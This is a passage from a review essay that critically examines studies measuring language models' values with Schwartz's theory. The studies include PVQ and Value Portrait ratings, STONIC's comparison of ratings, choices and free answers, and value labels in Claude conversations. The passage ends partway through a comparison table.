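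Song and colleagues infer from the last column that models cannot reflect these group differences in what they would write. They may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. The left-wing and right-wing personas moved the probabilities in almost the same direction (the cosine between the two shifts, calculated from the published averages, is 0.93). Left and right differ from the average European in opposite ways, so one persona was bound to look accurate and the other badly wrong. As with GPT-4o, the shift seems to come mostly from having any persona at all. But both personas raised Benevolence and Universalism and lowered Security, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern, so personas don't always make models less kind.

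### Telling a model what to value

In the steering experiment, Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with a one-line profile stating that it values, for example, Benevolence, followed by a definition. Each of the ten values rose when the prompt named it, but only four rose more than every other value. The table also gives each value's average change under the nine prompts that named a different value, calculated from the published results.

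| Value named in the prompt | Change in that value | Its average change under the other nine prompts | Value that rose most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | +0.66 | −0.28 | Universalism |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | −0.35 | Security (+1.08) |
| Tradition | +0.70 | +0.01 | Conformity (+0.75) |
| Conformity | +0.38 | +0.13 | Security (+0.45) |
| Security | +0.56 | +0.39 | Self-Direction (+0.84) |
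| Power | +0.55 | −0.10 | Power |
| Achievement | +0.19 | −0.02 | Self-Direction (+0.63) |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | −0.04 | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | +0.33 | −0.18 | Hedonism (+0.67) |
| Self-Direction | +0.48 | +0.30 | Self-Direction |

Benevolence gained only 0.11, while Security gained 1.08, and Han and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of Benevolence. The third column makes this doubtful. Profiles that named another value lowered Benevolence by 0.35 on average, and the demographic personas, which named no value, lowered it by 0.45. Compared with other profiles, the instruction to value Benevolence raised it by about half a point, which ranks in the middle of the ten values. By the same comparison, the prompts for Security, Self-Direction, Achievement and Conformity had much less effect.

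Part of the jump in Security has the same cause. The other nine value prompts raised Security by an average of 0.34, about as much as the demographic personas did. The remaining 0.7 points or so may arise because the definition of Security includes the stability and harmony of relationships, and a model told to care for the people around it may favor advice that keeps relationships safe.

Another possibility is a partial ceiling effect. GPT-4o already scores high on Benevolence without a prompt. It may already have agreed strongly with the answers that really express Benevolence, and had no reason to change its ratings of the rest. For example, one answer that counts towards Benevolence is that a wife should accept her husband's vegetarian cooking or cook more herself, and it's not obvious why a kinder person would agree with that. A full ceiling effect is less plausible because GPT-4o's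 average rating of the Benevolence items was probably around 4.4 out of 6, judging from its uncentred scores on the personality items, so it could have gone higher.

Ratings of individual items, or an instruction to reject Benevolence, would settle much of this. After that instruction, the score should fall a long way if the problem is a ceiling, but hardly move if GPT-4o doesn't understand the value or the items don't measure it. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) has suitable prompts, ranging from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects", for 32 values from Schwartz's and three other frameworks.

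Written replies offer some evidence of a ceiling, meaning that values with high starting scores have less room to rise. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had an older 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues, first with a neutral prompt and then with an instruction to write a response that aligns with a named value. A classifier labelled whether each value was present, and they converted the labels into a score from 0 to 1. The average over the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Universalism started highest and gained only 0.12 (from 0.81 to 0.93), while Self-Direction started lowest and gained 0.46. Benevolence rose from 0.61 to 0.80, so this model could at least write more benevolently on request. A ceiling can't explain the result for Conformity, which started at 0.44 and reached only 0.54.

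The classifier is the weak point of that study. It was trained on the ValueNet labels, which poorly predict who agrees with a text, and it reproduced even those labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.66). Abbo and Belpaeme also chose a model without safety training so that refusals wouldn't interfere, which means commercial chatbots may respond differently.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the other nine values changed as Schwartz's circle predicts, with a prompt for one value raising its neighbours and lowering its opposites. The Power prompt lowered Universalism, an opposite, by 1.10 and raised Achievement, a neighbour, by 0.49. They list several more pairs that behaved as expected, but some pairs they leave out did not. The Tradition prompt lowered neighbouring Benevolence by 0.75, and the Security prompt raised Self-Direction, which belongs to the opposite group, by 0.84.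 Some of the agreement with the circle comes from items that count towards several values.

### Do human links between values and behaviour reappear?

Earlier work by Rozen and colleagues showed that models told to hold one value reproduce the circular structure of human values on the PVQ. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested whether such models also report the same behaviour as people who hold those values.

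Their prompts ask the model to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and then describe what such a person wants. They gave each of the ten prompts to seven open-weight models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B, and asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. The models answered more than five million questions in all, from the 40-item PVQ and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality. One of the five is a game in which the respondent can either keep 15 shekels or give them up so that an unknown partner and a charity each receive 15.

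To compare these answers with a human study, Yehudai and colleagues mixed them into simulated populations. The simplest mix has equal shares of answers from the ten prompts. Others follow survey research in which up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and the most successful of these used answers from the model without any value prompt for that 53%. The researchers then correlated values with behaviour across the simulated people and checked whether the pattern of correlations matched the published human pattern. An agreement of 1 in the table would mean the two patterns match perfectly.

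| Questionnaire | People in the human studies | Average agreement, seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity game | 46 students | 0.78 |
| Frequency of 85 everyday behaviours | Roughly 2,000 adults and students | 0.73 |
| Big Five personality traits | 246 students | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 585 young adults | 0.39 |

The links found in people reappeared for most models and questionnaires. Qwen3-235B had the highest average agreement (0.68). The clearest failure was Llama-3-8B on helping and sharing, with an agreement of −0.04. The best result in the table has the weakest human benchmark, since correlations from 46 students are very uncertain. Yehudai and colleagues report that nearly all of the agreements are statistically significant, but they resampled only the models' answers, so their test does not account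 for the uncertainty in the human figures.

This is less impressive the more the prompts reveal the expected answers. The description of Universalism mentions environmental protection, and one of the causes is environmental organisations. The description of Benevolence mentions being helpful, and an item in another questionnaire is about how often the respondent helps people. A model could produce these links just by following the text. Prompts that named the value without describing it produced the expected oppositions between values less consistently. But the descriptions can't explain everything, since they don't mention extraversion, for instance, and the two questionnaires whose content is closest to the descriptions have the lowest agreement.

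In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in, so each model had to infer the person's values from the ratings. Average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as with the description (0.68 against 0.66), but Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that stronger models use such implicit cues better, but the Qwen3 result hardly supports this.

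The advantage of a realistic population is also smaller than the paper's abstract implies. The mix with 53% unprompted answers averaged 0.83 on the structure of the values, where 1 again means a perfect match with people, and the equal mix averaged 0.79. For the links between values and behaviour, the equal mix did slightly better for all seven models.

All five measures of behaviour are questionnaires, including the game, which is played without real money. The measure of agreement also compares only the pattern of the correlations, so two sets can agree even when one is several times stronger than the other. A simulated population could therefore score well here and still exaggerate how much values matter for behaviour, much as the demographic personas of Song and colleagues exaggerated the differences between groups. Someone testing a survey on such a population before paying real participants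 could learn which values probably go with a behaviour, but not how strongly.

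## Do the scores predict what models write and do?

Yehudai and colleagues found that models told to hold a value behave like people who hold it, but they measured behaviour with more questionnaires. In a broader test, they also gave the models 50 yes-or-no statements for each of many opinions and traits. Prompts for Conservation and Self-Enhancement values produced more agreement with conservative political statements than prompts for the other two groups of values, as research on people would suggest. But agreeing with a statement is still a form of rating, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice would want to know whether its ratings predict that advice.

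### Rating, choosing and writing

A test can record how a model rates a statement, which of two options it chooses, or what it writes when given no options. Chetvergov and colleagues describe an example from their benchmark STONIC in which these three methods produced different results. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, rated the five ready-made answers to one of the *Value Portrait* questions and gave the highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to the advice to focus on personal growth and build a support network. When it had to choose between pairs of the same answers, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own advice, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

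The model's rating and choice are hard to reconcile because it judged the same answers both times. The difference in its written advice is easier to explain, since a free reply can include ideas that none of the options mentioned and combine goals that the model would otherwise have to choose between.

There are good reasons to expect such gaps in a system trained on text. A model produces each response from its prompt, and by default separate requests share only the trained network. Its ratings, choices and replies will therefore agree only as far as training has made them agree. Questionnaire answers and personal advice mostly appear in different kinds of documents, so a model could learn to produce both well without learning to make them match. Developers then train chatbots largely to give good replies, which need not affect how the models rate themselves.

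Chatbots lack two things that help keep people's values and behaviour consistent. Yehudai and colleagues note that people seek out situations that suit their values, and that their choices then reinforce those values. A chatbot doesn't choose its users, and giving advice doesn't change its neural network. Even so, social psychologists have long known that people's stated attitudes often differ from their behaviour, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect match from a model.

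### From ratings to choices

Chetvergov and colleagues built STONIC to test whether kinds of response agree when the situation stays the same. Of its 5,144 situations, 104 are the *Value Portrait* questions. The others come from three collections with two options per situation: AIRiskDilemmas (3,000 conflicts over AI policy and deployment), DailyDilemmas (1,360 everyday decisions) and MoralChoice (680 short moral choices). Each model rated every option on its own, chose between the options in both orders, and wrote a brief answer without seeing the options. It also filled in the 40-item PVQ. This took 27,944 requests for each of the 35 configurations. The main results weight the four collections equally, so *Value Portrait* has a quarter of the weight but 2% of the situations.

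Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices. Most of the other 18 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The 17 all tended to choose the option they had earlier rated higher, in each of the four collections. Ten of them also passed stricter checks on completeness and on consistency across the collections.

In those ten models, the higher-rated option won between 67% and 86% of the time, with a median of about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. The two Qwen3.6 models had the highest rates, at 86% and 84%, and the next highest was 76%. Newer models may be more consistent, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that.

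For the *Value Portrait* answers alone, the median over the 17 configurations was only 62%. This may be partly because Chetvergov and colleagues count a pair with equal ratings as half a success, so a model that gives both answers a 5 scores 50% on that pair whichever one it chooses. *Value Portrait* consists mostly of acceptable advice, so ties are probably common, and the ratings may predict choices better than 62% when they differ. But ratings that often tie are of limited use for predicting which advice a model would give.

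The largest effect in STONIC was the models' preference for their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues paired each free answer with the ready-made options and had the model choose again, once in each order. They scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the ready-made one both times, and 0 if it switched. All 17 configurations with sufficiently complete data favoured their own answers. The median score was 0.79, so the median configuration chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of the comparisons.

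So what a model writes predicts what it will choose later, but this may have little to do with values. The prompt for the free answer asked what should be done and why, while many of the ready-made options give only an action. The model may choose the free answer because the reasons make it more complete, or because the model tends to choose text in its own style.

### From ratings to writing

To compare the value profile of a model's ratings with that of its writing, Chetvergov and colleagues used language models to identify the values each text supports. One language model extracted the views expressed in a text, and another, ValueLlama, judged whether each view was relevant to a value and whether it supported or opposed that value. They applied this method to both the ready-made options and the free answers. The *Value Portrait* answers therefore count towards the values they express,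 rather than the values of the people who agreed with them, as in the original benchmark.

The two methods hardly agree. For the *Value Portrait* answers, the typical correlation between the values in the text and the values of the people who endorsed it was close to zero, whether the text was scored with ValueLlama or with any of four alternative methods. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. So a high Benevolence score in STONIC does not mean the same thing as a high Benevolence score in *Value Portrait*, even when both come from the same answers.

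Within STONIC, the order of the ten values was most similar between ratings and choices, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.44 between ratings and free answers. The correlation between ratings and choices is higher partly because both use the same value scores for the same options, whereas each free answer is a new text with its own scores. Some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.44 would therefore have occurred even if each model's priorities had stayed the same.

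The results for individual situations are less encouraging. Chetvergov and colleagues measured how much more alike two profiles were when they came from the same situation than when they came from different ones. The median difference was about 0.67 for ratings and choices, on a scale where 1 means identical profiles, but only 0.07 for ratings and free answers. All 18 estimates were positive, so there is some connection, but a user could infer very little about the values in a model's own reply from which ready-made answer it rated highly.

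ValueLlama detected no value in almost half of the free answers, which limits this result. No configuration reached the coverage that Chetvergov and colleagues had required in advance, so they treat the question of a shared profile as unanswered. Having each model answer the same situation twice would help show how closely the answers could match the ratings at best. If the profiles of the two answers also differed a lot, the weak match with the ratings would mostly reflect noisy measurement.

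The researchers also trained simple statistical predictors on each model's internal state just before it answered. These predictors estimated the model's ratings well (a median correlation of 0.81 in instruction-tuned models) but the value scores of its free answers only weakly (0.25). Predictors of ratings trained on one collection still worked on the others, while predictors of choices did worse than their baseline. These results don't support the idea that one internal set of priorities produces all three kinds of response, but they don't rule it out either, because noise in the free answers' value scores would also make those scores hard to predict.

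### What a correlation of 0.04 means

The most discouraging result in STONIC is the correlation between the PVQ and free writing. The median across 14 configurations was 0.0367, with a range from −0.18 to 0.46, and eight of the 14 correlations were positive. Didenko and colleagues cite this result as showing virtually no alignment between questionnaire and free text, and use it to justify using only one response format in their own benchmark.

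The table shows where the average profiles differ. Rank 1 is the highest priority, and the columns are averages over 14, 18, 23 and 34 configurations.

| Basic value | PVQ | Rating options | Choosing | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
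| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Universalism ranks second on the PVQ but ninth in the models' writing. ValueLlama found it in only 4.5% of the free answers, and almost all of those supported it. Few of the situations give a model any reason to mention tolerance or the protection of nature, whereas the PVQ has items directly about both. Self-Direction, by contrast, came up in 28% of the answers, more than any other value, but many of those answers opposed it.

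A profile drawn from free writing therefore depends heavily on which values the situations bring up. Security ranked first in AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, Conformity in DailyDilemmas, and Benevolence in *Value Portrait*. The rank correlation between the first and last columns of the table is 0.15, or 0.37 without Universalism.

The PVQ column also correlates only weakly with the ratings of concrete options (0.10), and somewhat better with choices (0.42). These correlations are calculated from the published averages; Chetvergov and colleagues report no figures for individual models. If the main problem were that models' ratings differ from their writing, the PVQ should have agreed better with the other ratings. The larger difference seems to be between general portraits of people and concrete situations, or between the PVQ's scoring and ValueLlama's.

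A different scorer could change the result considerably. When Chetvergov and colleagues replaced ValueLlama with a classifier that marks only whether a value is present, Universalism rose from ninth place to first in the free answers. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which values were present (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.415 across 200 answers, each annotated three times).

The free-answer profile may not capture much about individual models. STONIC includes 13 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Tuning clearly changes how a model replies, yet the median change in score was at most 0.025 for any value, and −0.002 for Benevolence. The scores probably reflect what the situations call for more than what a particular model favours.

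Chetvergov and colleagues reasonably consider the near-zero correlation unsurprising, because the PVQ shares no items with the situations and uses a different format. The result is a good reason not to use a PVQ profile to predict what these models will write about dilemmas. To show that the models contradict their stated values in what they write, researchers would need situations that raise all ten values about equally often and labels that readers agree on. The study tested only open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters, so the correlation may not hold for the largest commercial models.

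### The same answers, rated and written

The laboratory that created *Value Portrait* compared it with the PVQ more directly. In *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate both the PVQ portraits and the *Value Portrait* answers. They later revised the paper under the title *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. The revised version reports a quite different experiment, with mostly different models and with probabilities in place of the *Value Portrait* ratings. The tests with one-line personas such as "left-wing" and "over 80" come from this version.

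In the first experiment, scores on the 40-item PVQ and on *Value Portrait* differed by an average of 0.74 points on the six-point scale. Choi and colleagues conclude that the two instruments give substantially different profiles, but their rank correlations suggest a smaller difference. The correlation between the two rankings of the ten values averaged 0.61 across models, and was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for the small GPT-4.1 nano. Choi and colleagues don't appear to have centred the scores, so a model that agrees more with portraits than with advice would show a large difference even if its priorities were the same. Qwen3-235B had the largest difference, 1.20 points, but its rank correlation was still 0.65.

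They attribute much of the agreement to Universalism and Benevolence, which rank high on both instruments, probably because developers train models on human preferences. The rest of the profile is less reliable. When they resampled the items, the 95% interval for a *Value Portrait* score averaged 0.72 points wide, enough to change the order of values with similar scores.

Missing centring probably also explains why models playing heroes scored higher on Power than models playing villains on *Value Portrait*. Choi and colleagues told nine models to play heroes (Harry Potter, Luke Skywalker, Martin Luther King and Gandhi) or villains (Voldemort, Darth Vader, Hitler and bin Laden). On the PVQ, the villains scored higher on Power and Achievement, as expected. On *Value Portrait*, the heroes scored higher on all ten values. Choi and colleagues infer that the models lack information about how such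 characters would respond to realistic questions. A simpler explanation is that models playing villains reject nearly all the advice in the answers. Even the answers linked to Power are fairly ordinary suggestions, so the villains score low on every value unless researchers subtract each villain's average rating.

Choi and colleagues also argue that the PVQ makes models look more consistent than they are. Across the ten models, ratings of PVQ-40 items for the same value correlated 0.44 on average, against 0.22 for *Value Portrait*. The models could name the value behind 89% of the PVQ-40 items but only 20% of the *Value Portrait* items, so perhaps they recognise what a portrait measures and answer accordingly. This is plausible, but the 20% figure is weak evidence for it, because a model that classed the advice to call old friends as Benevolence would be marked wrong based on the survey behind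 *Value Portrait*.

### How probable is the answer as a reply?

In the revised version, Choi and colleagues used a measure closer to what models write. They gave eight open-weight models only the question and calculated how probable each of the five ready-made answers was as the model's reply. A value's score is the log-probability of the answers linked to it, averaged first within each question and then across questions. This method has the advantage that the model doesn't have to describe itself or use a scale.

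The table compares the resulting profiles with the PVQ. It also includes the ratings from the first version and the figure from STONIC.

| Profiles compared | Models | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 8 | 0.74 |
| PVQ-40 and ratings of *Value Portrait* answers | 10 | 0.61 |
| PVQ-40 and probability of *Value Portrait* answers | 8 | 0.31 |
| The same, using average probability per token | 8 | −0.04 |
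| PVQ-40 and free answers in STONIC | 14 | 0.04 (median) |

For all eight models, the two PVQs agreed better with each other than with the probabilities, partly because they share many portraits in similar wording. Their agreement of 0.74 is therefore a high standard for any other measure to meet.

The table's rows describe different models, so they don't show a steady decline from rating to writing. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B appear in both versions of the paper and can be compared directly. For Qwen2.5-72B, the questionnaire's correlation, averaged over the two PVQs, was 0.23 with the *Value Portrait* ratings and 0.68 with the probabilities. For Qwen3-235B, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.49. The questionnaire predicted both models' probabilities at least as well as their ratings, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

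The fourth row of the table shows a problem with the method. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer answers are nearly always less probable. When Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average per token, which mostly removes the effect of length, the correlation with the PVQ-40 disappeared. They keep the whole-answer score as their main result because it corresponds to the probability of the complete reply. This choice is defensible, but it means the length of the ready-made answers strongly influences the profile.

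The scores also depend on the questions, because a question with predictable answers raises the score of every value linked to those answers. Choi and colleagues could have corrected for this by comparing each answer with the other four to the same question. Without that correction, it's hard to tell why Benevolence ranked first or second and Hedonism eighth or lower for all eight models. The models may be more inclined to write benevolent replies, or the benevolent answers may just be shorter or belong to questions with more predictable answers. The score for Self-Direction is especially uncertain because only 11 answers are linked to that value, compared with 64 for Power.

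Another problem is that a model might never write any of the five ready-made answers. To check this, Choi and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every question and ranked all 15 texts by probability. The best ready-made answer had a median rank of 4 across all models, which they consider good enough for comparing values. For both Gemma 3 models, however, the median rank was 11, so for at least half of the questions, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any ready-made answer. The good ranks for some other models may partly reflect length, because a chatbot's own replies are usually longer than the ready-made answers, which lowers their total probability. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't show how often models would write the ready-made answers in practice.

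Their results show that probability and self-rating can give different profiles. Nobody scored the models' own replies, so the results don't yet show which values those replies would support.

### Stable rankings of models

The most encouraging evidence comes from comparing models. On *GYROval*, a cultural benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, changing the role or topic moved the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The ranking also held for the 11 models that answered the same items in Russian and at a second temperature. So if one model chooses the more traditional option more often than another on questions about work, it will probably do so on questions about family life too.

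Trhlik and colleagues (2026), as described by Didenko and colleagues, found similar evidence in free text. They used classifiers to detect emotions and personality traits in what nine models wrote in five settings. They then measured how well the rankings of the models agreed across settings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. The models stayed in broadly the same order across settings, but the finer differences between them changed.

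*GYROval* shows that a model's choices predict its other choices, and Trhlik and colleagues show the same for its writing. Neither study tests whether a model that chooses the traditional option more often also writes more traditional advice. Didenko and colleagues' study is designed around a single format, so it doesn't test this either.

The evidence they review on whether forced choices match open answers is mixed. Moore and colleagues found relatively consistent views across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. But in a spot check for CDEval, the benchmark on which *GYROval* is modelled, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in each of those five cases, although a user would have seen none. The sample is only six answers from an older model, but it illustrates how even a perfectly stable choice can be a poor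 guide to an ordinary reply.

### How strong should the link be?

Two further results in Didenko and colleagues' review seem to count against value scores. Kovač and colleagues, who study how stable models' expressed values are across contexts, found that those values correlated below 0.3 with behaviour in a donation task. Shen and colleagues compared the weight a model gave to a value with its ratings of corresponding actions. The correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and several were negative or not significant.

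The upper end of this range is normal by human standards. In Schwartz's election data from Italy, the correlation between Universalism and the vote was −0.28, and even in a laboratory game the strongest correlation between a value and cooperation was 0.38. A correlation of 0.3 between a model's values and its donations would therefore be similar to human results, but a correlation of 0.1, or one in the wrong direction, would not.

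*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes a similar argument about personality. Earlier studies found large gaps between models' self-reports and their behaviour, but they relied on the five broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly in humans too. The paper contrasts these traits with the intentions measured under the Theory of Planned Behavior. Asking people whether they intend to do a particular thing predicts what they do considerably better. Value tests should therefore ask about the behaviour they are meant to predict. For example, asking a model how it would advise a user who wants to leave a secure job should predict that advice better than asking whether security matters to it.

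The comparison with people excuses only some of the weak results, because researchers want more from a model's score. Psychologists use values to explain tendencies across large groups and many actions, but a company choosing a chatbot wants to know how that one system will answer its customers. Researchers can also test a model in thousands of situations, which averages out much of the noise that weakens correlations in people. If the correlation were still 0.1 after that, the score would have little practical use.

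### What realistic items solve

Rating realistic answers solves part of the problem, since a model can judge advice without pretending to have a human life. STONIC suggests that a model's ratings of concrete options predict its choices between them, though the effect was modest for the *Value Portrait* answers. There is no comparable evidence that such ratings predict what a model writes.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality. It recommends behavioural tests that resemble real tasks and use psychological theory to cover the whole concept. It also recommends gathering evidence of ecological validity before interpreting the scores. *Value Portrait* follows the advice about theory and has realistic questions, but it still uses a questionnaire response format.

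How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Some systems use language models to grade other models' replies or choose the best of several drafts, and a test that records ratings is already close to that use. For a chatbot that gives advice, researchers would need to examine the advice. For example, they could take two models that *Value Portrait* places far apart on Security and have readers who don't know which is which compare their replies to the same worried users. If the readers can't tell which model gives more weight to safety, the difference in scores means little for those users.

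## Are Schwartz's ten values the right categories for a language model?

Even if a model's *Value Portrait* ratings predicted its advice perfectly, they would describe that advice using only the ten categories Schwartz designed for people. A model's most distinctive priorities could fall outside all ten. Researchers have investigated this by collecting the values that appear in models' own text and by having people and models rank the same statements.

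### What the theory offers

The main argument for keeping Schwartz's theory is the human data behind it, which lets researchers say whether a model gives a value such as Security more weight than particular groups of people do.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares 106 models with national populations. The models answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which had about 95,000 respondents in its latest wave, and the researchers marked which basic values each question counts towards or against. On their measure of distance, the two most different national groups were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest group. This comparison requires a set of values that applies to people as well as models.

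A study can use Schwartz's labels without measuring his values. In these results, the average person's top values are Universalism, Power and Conformity, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found that Power ranked last. The survey questions cover religion, politics, economics and social life, so the scores depend heavily on how the researchers assigned questions to values. The gap between models and people may well be real, since both answered the same questions, but the ten labels probably don't describe it correctly.

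*Do LLMs Have Values?* also defends the theory as balanced, because it includes values that oppose each other. A model could score high on everything in a plain list of virtues. Schwartz's circle predicts which values will compete, so a researcher can check which values score lower when a model's answers favour Security.

### Where a human scheme may not fit

Schwartz derived his values from human needs, but a language model has no body and doesn't belong to a group that must survive. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) therefore doubts that a score for "valuing hedonism" tells us anything meaningful about a model.

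Hedonism has no obvious counterpart in a language model if the score is supposed to show what the model enjoys. But if "the model's values" means the goals that its answers support, Hedonism clearly applies, because users can enjoy things even if the model can't. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found support for enjoyment in models' replies, including the view that art should bring joy rather than financial stress. It also calculated which of Schwartz's values distinguish the replies that people prefer from those they reject. Hedonism scored 1.0, the top of the scale, level with Benevolence.

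Tradition is harder to assign. If a user asks for a prayer and the model writes one, the text expresses religious devotion. Huang and colleagues found it debatable whether that value belongs to the model or only to the text the user requested.

The more serious problem is that none of the ten values centers on being accurate, admitting uncertainty or separating evidence from opinion, all of which developers want from models. The Schwartz Value Survey does include "honest", but as a term for Benevolence, next to loyalty and forgiveness, where it is a way of treating friends well. If a user asks whether their first novel is ready for a publisher and it isn't, gentle praise and frank criticism could both count as Benevolence, so the score would not show which the model gave.

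### The values in Claude's conversations

Huang and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they could analyse real conversations with its model Claude. They sampled 700,000 from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model removed those that depended mainly on facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the assistant had shown in each conversation, writing its own labels of one to four words rather than choosing from a fixed list. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply, a much broader definition than Schwartz's.

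This produced 3,307 different labels, with an average of four per conversation. An algorithm grouped the labels by meaning, and Huang and colleagues edited the group names by hand. The five top-level groups are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). They set the number of top-level groups in advance, so the result doesn't show that Claude's values naturally come in five kinds.

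The table lists the ten commonest labels. The last column is an interpretation based on Schwartz's definitions and does not come from the study.

| Value shown by Claude | Share of conversations | Closest basic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Benevolence |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | Conformity or Achievement, loosely |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Benevolence, if it means honesty |
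| Clarity | 16.6% | None |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Achievement, loosely |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | Achievement, loosely |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | Achievement |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | Self-Direction, loosely |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | None |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | None |

Only helpfulness and technical excellence fit Schwartz's categories well. But Huang and colleagues report that each of the ten values seems to have an equivalent in their list. Stimulation, for example, corresponds to intellectual curiosity and playfulness. So the ten values do occur in Claude's replies, but the replies also show much that these values don't describe.

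A defender of Schwartz could answer that clarity and thoroughness are marks of good work rather than values, since people don't choose a career for the sake of clarity. Huang and colleagues point out that transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied less across tasks than Claude's other values, which meets the part of Schwartz's definition that requires values to hold across situations. Yet the fact that a quality appears in nearly every kind of task is little evidence of which goal a model will choose when two conflict.

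Honesty is different because it also appeared in conflicts with users. When users expressed a liking for deception, mostly while trying to get harmful content, Claude's replies tended to express honesty, ethical integrity and harm prevention. A value profile should record this sort of priority.

The frequencies are uncertain. The extraction prompt's first instruction was to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them, which must have favoured helpfulness. Human reviewers approved the extracted values in 98.8% of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations, and nobody tested how well they agreed with one another. Some labels may also describe the user more than Claude. In 20.1% of the conversations where Claude supported a value the user had expressed, Claude and the user were given the same value label.

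### Five factors from models' answers

Ye and colleagues tried to build a replacement for Schwartz's scheme by adapting the psycho-lexical approach. Psychologists developed this approach on the assumption that a language will have words for the most important differences between people. Traditionally, researchers collect these words from dictionaries, have people rate themselves on them, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together.

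Ye and colleagues instead took their value words from model outputs. They gathered text from four existing collections, extracted short statements that express a value, and had a language model name the values behind them. This yielded 1,183 different values, of which they kept 123 after removing near-duplicates.

To get respondents who differed from one another, Ye and colleagues next combined 33 models with 21 prompts, which made 693 simulated respondents. Each answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. ValueLlama, which STONIC also uses, scored the answers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that vary together, and kept five groups.

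| Factor | Number of values | Strongest examples | Alpha | Strongest correlation with a basic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 | Benevolence, 0.645 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 | Security, −0.779 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 | Security, 0.624 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 | Achievement, 0.655 |
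| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, use of evidence, logic | 0.722 | Universalism, 0.465 |

(The factors contain 92 values in total, because the researchers dropped those that did not fit clearly.)

Four of the factors look similar to Schwartz's values. Risk-Taking, for example, correlates 0.590 with Openness to Change and −0.688 with Conservation, so it largely reproduces one of the two main oppositions in Schwartz's circle. Rationality is new, and Ye and colleagues take its low correlations with all ten basic values as a sign that models' values diverge from human ones. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the ten values together could predict Rationality better than any single one does.

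Schwartz's scheme has no separate category for honesty, and Rationality doesn't provide one either. Honesty, accuracy and transparency all fall under Social Responsibility, among 40 other values such as teamwork and democracy. A model that is considerate but careless with facts could still score high on that factor.

A deeper problem is that 20 of the 21 prompts told the model to hold particular values, using value anchors that Rozen and colleagues had based on Schwartz's theory. Ye and colleagues argue that favouring one value does not affect how the others relate to each other, but Rozen and colleagues found that such prompts make models' values follow the human pattern. The five factors therefore partly describe how models imitate people with Schwartz's values. A system that described the models' own answers would have to be based on differences between models without such prompts, and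 33 models are too few for a stable analysis of 123 values.

### Does the new system predict more?

Ye and colleagues compared their system with two versions of Schwartz's, one with the ten basic values and one with the four higher-order values.

| Test | Five factors | Four higher-order values | Ten basic values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
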